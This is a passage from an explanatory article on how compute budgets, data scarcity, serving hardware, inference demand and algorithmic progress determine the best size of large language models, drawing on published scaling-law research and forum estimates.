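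The curve gets flatter at large budgets because both penalties shrink, so choosing the wrong model size raises the loss by less. But in the formula, a model half the best size still wastes the same share of the budget in a billion-dollar run as in a thousand-dollar one.

### The best ratio depends on the model and the data

The corrected Chinchilla fit gives 20 tokens per parameter for one type of model and one collection of text. According to a summary by Besiroglu and colleagues, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that better text lowers this ratio, so a developer with better text should train a larger model on fewer tokens.

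The best model size can also depend on how much text the model processes at once. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 672 training runs of Transformers, the standard design for language models, and xLSTM, an alternative that needs less arithmetic for long texts. The analysis included the arithmetic for attention, which 6ND leaves out. With longer texts, attention used more of each Transformer's budget and the best size fell. The best size for xLSTM hardly changed, and it was larger than the Transformer's at the same budget. For Transformers, the exponent matched the one that Porian and colleagues had found.

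The formula may also have the wrong form. It adds the two penalties, which implies that an extra parameter helps by the same amount however much text the model sees. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Farseer, an open collection of 404 training runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and on their own set of 134 runs. In both sets, increasing parameters and data together helped more than the additive formula allows. The formula was accurate in the middle of the range but inaccurate where a model was very large or very small for its data.

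Their remedy adds one exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the two collections, the best fit had k between 0.31 and 0.45. When Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to the lower-compute Farseer runs and predicted the highest-compute ones, the average error was 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula and 0.6% for the new one. The new formula also did better in most tests than the Farseer team's nine-parameter law, but Videau and colleagues had trouble fitting that law, so the comparison may understate its accuracy. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula was little better than the Chinchilla formula.

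The extra exponent doesn't alter the derivation, because the split that minimises the sum inside the brackets also minimises any positive power of it. But it does change the fitted constants, and therefore the recommended model size. For the Farseer data, the two formulas give optimal numbers of tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of ten at a budget just ten times beyond the experiments, and by a factor of about 100 at frontier budgets. By the shortcut, a hundredfold difference in this ratio means a tenfold difference in model size.

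The two collections of runs also show opposite trends. As budgets grow, the best number of tokens per parameter falls in the Farseer runs and rises in the researchers' own. A developer therefore has good reason to run experiments on its own data and to distrust a ratio measured on someone else's.

### Sparse models

The derivation so far assumes a dense model. In a mixture of experts, the budget limits only the active parameters, but those inactive for one token are still useful because other tokens use them. A scaling law for these models needs sparsity as a third variable.

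A simple extension of the formula shows how the best size moves. Suppose that a model with N active parameters and sparsity S performs as well as a dense model with N × S^θ parameters. If θ is 0, the extra experts add nothing, and if θ is 1, they are as good as ordinary parameters. Minimising the loss as before multiplies the best number of active parameters by

S^(−θα/(α + β))

With 8x sparsity, an illustrative θ of 0.5, the refitted constants and Llama 3's budget, the best sparse model has about 373 billion active parameters, compared with 619 billion for the best dense model. It trains on 17 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion and has about 3 trillion total parameters. The true θ may differ from 0.5, which would change these amounts, but for any θ above 0 and up to 1, the best sparse model has fewer active parameters, more training tokens and more total parameters than the best dense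 one. Two developers with the same budget can therefore announce models of very different sizes, each well chosen for its design.

If θ were constant, more sparsity would always lower the loss. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that adding experts helps less as models get larger, which suggests that θ falls with size. But they trained every model on the same number of tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this understated the benefit of experts. Hardware also limits how much sparsity helps. In the example from Sarkar and colleagues, a less sparse model made better use of a fixed cluster. The total parameters also have to fit in memory, which the loss formula doesn't account for.

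### When unique text runs out

The larger budgets require a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. Their formula assumes that no token is repeated during training.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP but only 15 trillion unique tokens. It could train a model of 12 trillion parameters on them once, or a model of about 3 trillion parameters on them four times. The Chinchilla formula can't compare these options because it treats repeated tokens as new ones. A 2023 extension of the formula by Muennighoff and colleagues gives repeated data less value with each pass.

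Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, add a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. Write U for the number of unique tokens, and keep D for the total including repeats. Their formula combines three penalties:

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

Here a is a fitted constant, no longer the growth exponent. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it is the natural logarithm of 128,000, about 11.8. The second line keeps the loss between E and L₀, whereas in the Chinchilla formula the loss grows without limit as the data shrinks to zero.

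The third penalty grows with the number of parameters. With unlimited training on a fixed amount of unique data, the second penalty disappears, and the loss is lowest at

N = (αa × U^δ/(γc))^(1/(α + γ))

Beyond this size, a larger model performs worse, however much compute the developer uses. Bryant and Liu observed this in a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, where the best model size for 60,000 training images was about 250,000 parameters. They recorded the lowest loss each model reached during training, so stopping earlier would not have removed the effect.

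The formula gave the most accurate predictions in 16 of 18 tests against five others, using nine sets of runs that included five published collections of language-model runs. One of the two exceptions was predicting the most expensive runs of small language models trained repeatedly on children's stories, which is close to the case that matters here. The formula can also account for the cost of data. When new text is free, the Chinchilla split is best. As text becomes more expensive, it becomes better to use a smaller collection and train on it more times.

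When unique data is scarce, the amount of text available limits how large a model can usefully be. A model at that limit may still be unable to do what its developer wants.

### A best size for every budget

The formula gives a best parameter count N for any positive compute budget C. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that the best size is 400 million parameters for a budget of 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 10 billion for 1.2 × 10²² and a trillion for 1.3 × 10²⁶. All three models are compute-optimal for their budgets, even though the 400-million-parameter one can do very little.

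The predicted loss also falls smoothly along this line. With the refitted constants, ten times the budget removes about a third of the loss above E, and halving the loss above E takes nearly 50 times the budget. The curve has no step or bend at which a model becomes good enough. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss is also uncertain, because the estimate of E depends on the choice of formula. For their own runs, Videau and colleagues estimated E at 1.75 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with theirs.

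Kaplan and colleagues singled out one size, about a trillion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. Their trends contradicted each other there, because the predicted loss fell below what that much data should allow. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance near this point, and warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The conjecture was about how much there is to learn from text, not what a model of that size could do. It also relied on the best amount of data growing slowly with compute, which the Chinchilla results contradicted.

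The same researchers cautioned that smooth improvements in loss may hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. If an ability appeared at a particular size, the formula would not show it.

Meta's fitted law based the best size for Llama 3 on the compute budget. With ten times the compute, it would have given about 1.2 trillion parameters, and with a tenth of the compute, about 136 billion, even if Meta had wanted the model to perform the same tasks.

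## How does the hardware that runs a model limit its size?

The loss formula does not account for running the model after training. A developer can spread a training run over tens of thousands of chips and wait months for the result, but a user expects an answer within seconds, from a group of chips small enough for revenue to cover its cost. A model that makes the best use of a training budget can therefore be too large to run at an acceptable speed or price.

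### Fitting the parameters into memory

A running model keeps its parameters in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI chip. The space they need is the total number of parameters, not just the active ones, multiplied by the size of each, which is two bytes at 16-bit precision.

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how memory determined the model's size. The team wanted an open model of roughly GPT-3's scale that other researchers could run on one server with eight 40 GB A100 chips. At two bytes each, 130 billion parameters take up 260 GB of the server's 320 GB. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have needed 350 GB, and so a server with more expensive 80 GB chips.

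The training budget was better suited to a smaller model. The team had 96 such servers for 60 days and trained on 400 billion tokens, about three per parameter. By the 6ND rule that is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Zeng and colleagues cite the Chinchilla study's finding that most large models had been trained on too little text, but they had set out to build a model on the scale of 100 billion parameters, and the server limited how far above that they could go.

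Rounding GLM-130B's parameters to 4 bits each cut the memory it needed to about 70 GB, so it could run on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each. Its MMLU score stayed at 44.8%, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 80.2% to 79.5%. The same rounding failed on BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, because some of its layers have a wider spread of values and lose more precision.

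OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as having 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active ones. At 16 bits per parameter, it would need 234 GB of memory, or three 80 GB chips. OpenAI stored the expert parameters, about 98% of the total, at 4.25 bits each, which shrinks the model to about 65 GB and lets it fit on one chip. This compression was already in place during post-training.

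The memory left over after loading the parameters holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a request so that the attention mechanism doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, so a developer who fills the memory with parameters can serve only a few people at a time.

### Why a chain of racks slows the model down

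A developer can split a model that is too large for one chip across several. Within a scale-up system, such as a server or a rack, the links between chips are fast enough for them to work almost as one machine, and all the chips read their shares of the parameters simultaneously. Links between racks are slower. If a model needs more than one rack, the developer can put the first layers on one rack and the next layers on another, so that each token passes through the racks in turn.

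To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Each token needs only a few experts, but the chips process many users' tokens at once, and together these use nearly all the experts. The model also can't start on a token until it has produced the previous one. A chain of racks can stay busy by working on different requests at different stages, but each user still waits for every token to pass through the whole chain.

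Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on an internet forum, turned this into a limit on model size in 2026. His figures are one person's estimates. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, which have about 14 TB of high-bandwidth memory each, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The target is 80 tokens per second for each user. Nesov assumes that the system drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, which yields three tokens per pass. Each pass may then take 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.
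2. A GB200 chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory. If half the memory holds parameters, reading them takes 12 milliseconds per rack.
3. With P racks in the chain, reading the parameters takes 12P milliseconds.
4. At any moment each rack works on only 1/P of the requests, so it reads 1/P of its cache. Over the whole chain this adds 12 milliseconds, however many racks there are.
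5. The total, 12P + 12, has to stay within 37.5, so the chain can have at most two racks.
6. Half the memory of two racks is nearly 14 TB. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, that holds about 27 trillion parameters.

More memory does not always raise the limit. The later GB300 rack has 20 TB, but its chips take 36 milliseconds to read their memory, so the target allows only one rack and 20 trillion parameters.

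The limit also depends heavily on the chosen speed. At 40 tokens per second, the same formula gives a limit of five GB200 racks and about 69 trillion parameters. Storing the parameters at 8 bits instead of 4 would halve the parameter limit at either speed. Nesov leaves out most network delays and the time for arithmetic, and he expects the real speed at his limit to be nearer 60 tokens per second than 80.

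A model can be much larger if its developer accepts slow and expensive answers. Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the hardware of the time could serve a model of about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. OpenAI was then charging $10 per million for GPT-4o, one of its leading models.

A reader of Nesov's calculation objected that developers can put one layer's experts on different racks, so that the racks read them in parallel. DeepSeek-V3 already spreads its experts across more than one server. Nesov replied that this would add two network delays to every layer, and he doubted that the largest models could do this without losing speed or costing considerably more to run.

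Different chips change the calculation too. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes how the chip maker Cerebras would run Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI with about 3 trillion parameters. Each Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 GB of on-chip memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a single copy of the model needs a chain of 59 wafers. Passing results from one wafer to the next takes about 2 millionths of a second, so the transfers add only about 0.12 milliseconds in total. Chieng gives speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models of this kind. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the design shows that a long chain can be fast if each stage reads its memory quickly.

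### What each year's hardware could serve

Nesov compared the limit with the best model size for each year's training budget. For a model with 8x sparsity, he assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter, three times the ratio Meta found for dense models. At that ratio, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have √(2 × 10²⁶/(6 × 120)), or about 530 billion, active parameters and 4.2 trillion parameters in total.

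| Year of model | Training budget, in FLOP | Active parameters | Total parameters wanted | Most that hardware could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 900 billion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
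| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |

By these estimates, the hardware that runs models limited their size most in 2024. Training clusters had grown about tenfold in a year, but developers still ran their models on eight-chip servers. A developer could either train a smaller model than its budget called for or accept one that was slow and expensive to run. Racks with 72 chip packages then removed most of this constraint.

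The 2028 row assumes 30x sparsity, which Nesov thinks will become practical for the largest models only with that year's racks. He expects the training budget to be the tighter limit again from then on, because the hardware could serve a larger model than developers can afford to train. The rows for 2027 and later assume that developers have 200 trillion tokens of unique data. When more would be needed to match the training budget, Nesov makes up half the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, by repeating data and the other half by enlarging the model. The enlargement accounts for more than half of the active parameters in the 2028 row.

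The later rows depend on guesses about data centres that companies haven't built yet and chips that Nvidia hasn't yet shipped in volume. One commenter cited reports of another delay to the racks on which the 2028 figure is based. Another preferred a scaling law with more tokens per parameter at large budgets, which would make the desired model sizes smaller. The second commenter also noted that outsiders don't know how much data the leading companies have.

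Sparsity drew the most disagreement. Open models such as Kimi K2 already have a sparsity of about 32, and in a discussion under *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, a reader asked why closed models would still be at 8. Nesov argues elsewhere that Chinese developers have little training compute and older servers that hold about a trillion parameters, so high sparsity lets them use that capacity with little compute. He argues that for a fixed number of total parameters, a less sparse model is better but takes more compute to train and run. Outsiders can't settle the question because the closed developers haven't published their figures.

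The larger models in this table are not necessarily more capable in proportion to their size. In the comments on *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines, takeoff, alignment and China*, another forum post, a reader expected a jump in the length of task a model could complete because of the 240 trillion figure. Nesov disagreed, writing that total parameters "shouldn't directly matter for capabilities", especially at 30x sparsity.

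### Training a smaller model for longer

Even a model that fits comfortably in memory costs more to run the larger it is. Serving one token takes a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter. If users send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT

A smaller model reduces both terms, but it needs more training tokens to reach the same loss. Developers use "overtraining" to mean training a model smaller than the compute-optimal size on more data than a model of the compute-optimal size would need.

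Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, reverse the usual problem. Instead of fixing the compute, they fix the loss and look for the N and D that reach it with the least total compute. At the best size, the condition from the previous section gains one factor:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + T/(3D))

If a model has no users, T is zero and the equations give the Chinchilla split. If it serves three times as many tokens as it trained on, the factor is 2, so the best model has a larger parameter penalty and a smaller data penalty. The equations have no general algebraic solution for N, so Sardana and colleagues solve them numerically.

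In the paper's main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. The table shows the calculation with the paper's constants.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.58 trillion | about 1.24 trillion |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Compute for serving 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
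| Total | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model costs 16% more to train but saves 17% overall. The developer could not shrink it indefinitely, because by the same formula a model with fewer than about 1.3 billion parameters would never reach that loss, however much text it was trained on.

Chips are much less efficient when they generate text than when they train, so FLOP counts understate the case for smaller models. Sardana and colleagues assume 50% utilisation for training and for reading users' prompts, but 1% for generation. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 5 trillion tokens of demand. The model that minimises FLOP has 16.4 billion parameters and saves 16%, while the one that minimises cost in dollars has 8.6 billion parameters, is trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, and saves 58%.

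The method requires a forecast of demand before training starts, and it applies the loss formula far outside the range in which researchers had tested it. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, which only the smallest model reached. However, formulas fitted to ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of the extra text, so the best amount of overtraining is probably smaller than the calculation suggests.

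Developers now train some small models on very large amounts of data. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The largest companies have a financial reason to do this, because smaller models cost less to run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent more than three times as much in 2024 on serving users as on final training runs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites older figures from Google, which attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to running models.

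### Long reasoning and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which greatly increases T. OpenAI reports that its smaller gpt-oss model used more than 20,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. Nearly all of these are generated tokens, the more expensive kind. Speed also matters more, because at 50 tokens per second, which is fast enough for reading, a user waits almost seven minutes for 20,000 tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that faster generation lets a model do more reasoning in the same time.

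A developer can also have a model attempt a problem several times. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added the number of attempts, k, to the scaling law. They capped the compute per problem, 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, so a model half the size could make twice as many attempts. They fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The best models were much smaller than the Chinchilla split recommends and had trained on far more text.

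One comparison used two models with equal training budgets, one with 37 million parameters trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter and one with 455 million trained on about 20. The limit allowed the small model about 27 attempts at each LAMBADA question and the large one about two. The small model found the right word in at least one attempt on 49.9% of questions, and the large one on 27.3%. Counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct is useful only when something can pick out the correct answer, such as a test suite for a program. Both models were far smaller than frontier models, and the results favored small models somewhat less after post-training.

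*Kinetics* (2025) criticises earlier work on reasoning costs for counting arithmetic while largely overlooking the time spent reading memory. A long chain of reasoning builds up a long cache, which the chips have to read for every new token. The 2N estimate leaves this out, so halving a model's parameters may not halve the cost of running it. Erdil adds that a small model may lose track of a long text or miss patterns that a hard problem requires, so a larger model may make better use of a generous budget.

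Reinforcement learning makes generation part of training. If the developer trains on every attempt the model writes, each token takes about 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to learn from. The total of 8N is four times the compute needed to serve a token to a user. A run that generates G tokens therefore affects the best model size as much as serving 4G extra tokens would, and the low utilisation of chips during generation makes the run more expensive still. A model too large for the available racks generates slowly, which slows reinforcement learning as well as serving.

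### How frontier models shrank

Until 2023, each leading model was much larger than the last. Erdil traces the growth from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, a figure that OpenAI has not confirmed. On that trend, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. But Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

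Erdil worked these figures out from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, and charged a sixth of the original GPT-4's price per output token. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply servers with H200 chips could run smaller versions of GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. It also depends on OpenAI's profit margin, which he had to guess. Open models, whose sizes are public, support the general trend. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored better overall than the original GPT-4.

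Erdil attributes the decline mainly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which made overtraining worthwhile. Erdil's other reasons are that developers had switched from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling law, that reasoning had made fast generation more valuable, and that developers could use large models to write training text for smaller ones. The memory limit probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because Erdil's estimates are well below the 1.1 to 1.3 trillion parameters that Nesov thinks 2024 servers could handle at 4 bits. They are not far below the limit at 8 bits, though.

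### Evidence that they have grown again

Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Among open models, published total parameter counts have grown from 405 billion for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024 to about a trillion for Kimi K2 and about 3 trillion for Kimi K3.

The evidence for closed models is indirect. Thompson, who compiles estimates of model sizes, reports a method that Bojie Li of Pine AI published in April 2026. Li estimates a model's size from how many facts it can recall, reasoning that facts take up space in the parameters, and calibrates the method on 89 open models of known size. It gives about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Even the low end is above the 1.8 trillion attributed to GPT-4. The estimate could be too high if OpenAI's training data or methods teach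 a model more facts per parameter than open developers' do.

Forum estimates are consistent with this but add little independent support. One commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10 trillion total parameters for Anthropic's Mythos and 6 to 7 trillion for an OpenAI model code-named Spud, based on what the companies' newest hardware could hold. These estimates assume that developers size their models to the hardware, so they can't also be evidence for it.

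The consultancy Omdia found that the parameter counts of the largest models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the two years before, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*. This seems to contradict the idea that models are growing again, but a slow average over five years is compatible with a fall followed by a recovery, and the average depends on which unpublished sizes the analysts include. The first attempts to return to larger models also went badly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025.

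Open models have grown in total parameters but not in active ones. Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many total parameters as the largest Llama 3 model but uses about a twelfth as many for each token.

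## How do better algorithms trade off against model size?

The sizes calculated so far assume a fixed training method. But developers keep finding better model designs, training procedures and data, and each improvement changes how much compute a given result requires.

A compute multiplier, m, is the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for the same result. If m is 2, a run of C/2 FLOP with the new method matches a run of C FLOP with the old one. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model that reaches 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds such improvements, many with multipliers of about 1.2, some about 2, and a rare few about 10.

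### Two ways to spend a gain

A developer can use the gain to reach the old quality more cheaply. The budget falls from C to C/m, and the shortcut for model size, N = √(C/6r), becomes

N_new = √(C/(6rm)) = N_old/√m

Here r is the number of training tokens per parameter. The token count also falls by a factor of √m, so a fourfold gain halves both model size and training tokens, and a hundredfold gain cuts both to a tenth. The factor is a square root because the formula has parameters and tokens grow at the same rate. If the best model size instead grows as compute to the power a, that size falls by a factor of m^a.

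The developer can also spend the full budget and get a better model. The compute C and the tokens per parameter r are unchanged, so the formula gives the same size as before. With Llama 3's budget and 20 tokens per parameter, the best dense model still has about 563 billion parameters. After a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, that model reaches a loss that the old method would have needed four times the compute and about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach.

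At a fixed budget, a better algorithm changes the best model size only if it changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The move from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's raised the recommended ratio. Other improvements change the ratio indirectly, by making either parameters or data more useful.

### Saving parameters or saving data

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, describe better methods as increases in a model's "effective" parameters and "effective" data. Suppose that a new method makes each parameter worth p old ones and each token worth q old ones. The loss formula becomes

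L = E + A/(pN)^α + B/(qD)^β

The method performs like the old one with pN parameters and qD tokens, which would have taken pq times the compute, so m = p × q. From this the effect on size follows:

- To reach the same loss as before, the developer needs N/p parameters and D/q tokens.
- With the same budget as before, the best number of parameters changes by a factor of √(q/p), if parameters and tokens grow at the same rate.

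The √m rule splits the gain evenly, with p and q both equal to √m. The table shows how much the split matters for a fourfold gain, starting from a model with 563 billion parameters trained on 11.3 trillion tokens.

| What the fourfold gain saves | Same quality as before | Same budget as before |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only (p = 4) | 141 billion parameters, 11.3 trillion tokens | 281 billion parameters, 22.5 trillion tokens |
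| Both equally (p = q = 2) | 281 billion parameters, 5.6 trillion tokens | 563 billion parameters, 11.3 trillion tokens |
| Data only (q = 4) | 563 billion parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion parameters, 5.6 trillion tokens |

A gain that saves only data doesn't shrink the compute-optimal model, and at a fixed budget it makes that model twice as large. A developer who wants lower running costs can still use the gain to build a smaller model by overtraining it on the improved data.

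Mixture-of-experts models use fewer active parameters, so they need more tokens per active parameter. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of conference slides, cites research showing that these models need more data as their total parameters grow, and adds that repeating text more than about twice hurts them more than it hurts dense models. A developer short of unique text may therefore benefit less from using mixtures of experts.

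Better text favors larger models relative to the amount of data: DeepSeek's researchers found that it lowered their best ratio of tokens to parameters. Methods that extract more from each token have the same effect. When unique text is scarce, they let a developer use a larger model before the data runs out.

It's hard to tell whether better algorithms have done more to improve the use of parameters or the use of data. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between a 2012 model and GPT-3 among four causes. They attributed 2.1% to better use of parameters, 16.8% to better use of data, and the rest to larger models and more text. If that split is right, algorithmic progress has mostly favoured larger models at a given budget. But Anson Ho later called this weak evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted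 most of the credit to better use of parameters. The estimate of the combined gain, m, was more stable.

### Estimates from published models

Researchers usually estimate m by measuring how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

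Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using each model's loss on standard collections of English text. They let p and q grow exponentially over time and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compute efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3.

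Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. By the √m rule, a 2023 model could then match a 2014-style model about 150 times its size. Ho and colleagues caution against such inferences. Their data contained no gain nearly that large, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones.

Loss on old text collections is an awkward measure for recent models, and any one benchmark soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

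ability = s × ln(C) + b

where s is the amount of ability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the method. To find s, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and only three families qualified, all from Meta's Llama series. The average s was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly multiplier was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

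That answer depends heavily on s. The first two Llama families gave yearly gains of about 5 and 4 times. Llama 3.1 gave about 20, because extra compute raised ability less in that family, which leaves more of the progress for better methods to explain. Across the three families, the range was 1 to 50 times a year. When the same researchers tracked the models with the best methods rather than the most capable models, their central estimate was 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

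The highest of the main estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line to their compute over time. The median line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives a factor of about 60. The post's forecast for the following year is a factor of around 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

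"Catch-up" progress means reaching an ability that some model already has. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because developers can learn from the leading model and even train on its output. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the benchmark study, thought the post's figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. But he agreed that a factor of 3 per year was too low for catch-up progress.

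### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular improvements. Their oldest baseline was the LSTM, the design that Transformers began replacing in 2017.

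Most of the individual improvements tested saved less than half the compute. Together, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, though multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Two changes that each save compute often fix part of the same problem, so their savings partly overlap.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was different because its benefit grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain for an early Transformer with Kaplan's split between parameters and data. At that scale, Chinchilla's split multiplies the gain by another 3.7 and the remaining changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360 times. The Transformer and Chinchilla's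 split, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The multiplier m therefore depends on the budget. If the saving were split evenly between parameters and data, a gain of 7.9 times would cut the model size needed for a given loss to about a third, and a gain of 352 times would cut it to a nineteenth. A developer can't use the multiplier from a frontier run to predict how small a model trained on a low budget could be.

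Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but their efficiency relative to dense Transformers doesn't grow, because the experts give a constant gain of about 2 times. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few inventions at larger scale.

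There is little evidence for this at large scale. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure extrapolates a trend by a factor of more than 100,000. Researchers have also spent years tuning large Transformers but very little time tuning large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

### How much comes from data

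Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and, increasingly, to text written by other models. They also pay contractors large sums for expert examples.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by training models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss isn't comparable between different text collections. Switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gains would give a factor of 44, but the joint gain was only about 15 over the six years,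 or 1.57 times a year.

Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large models can learn more from all kinds of text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a long training run has to repeat many times. Many of the changes to model recipes helped more by stopping large runs from failing than by saving compute. These changes make little difference in a small test, but a developer can't train a model with trillions of parameters without them.

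### Why the estimates disagree

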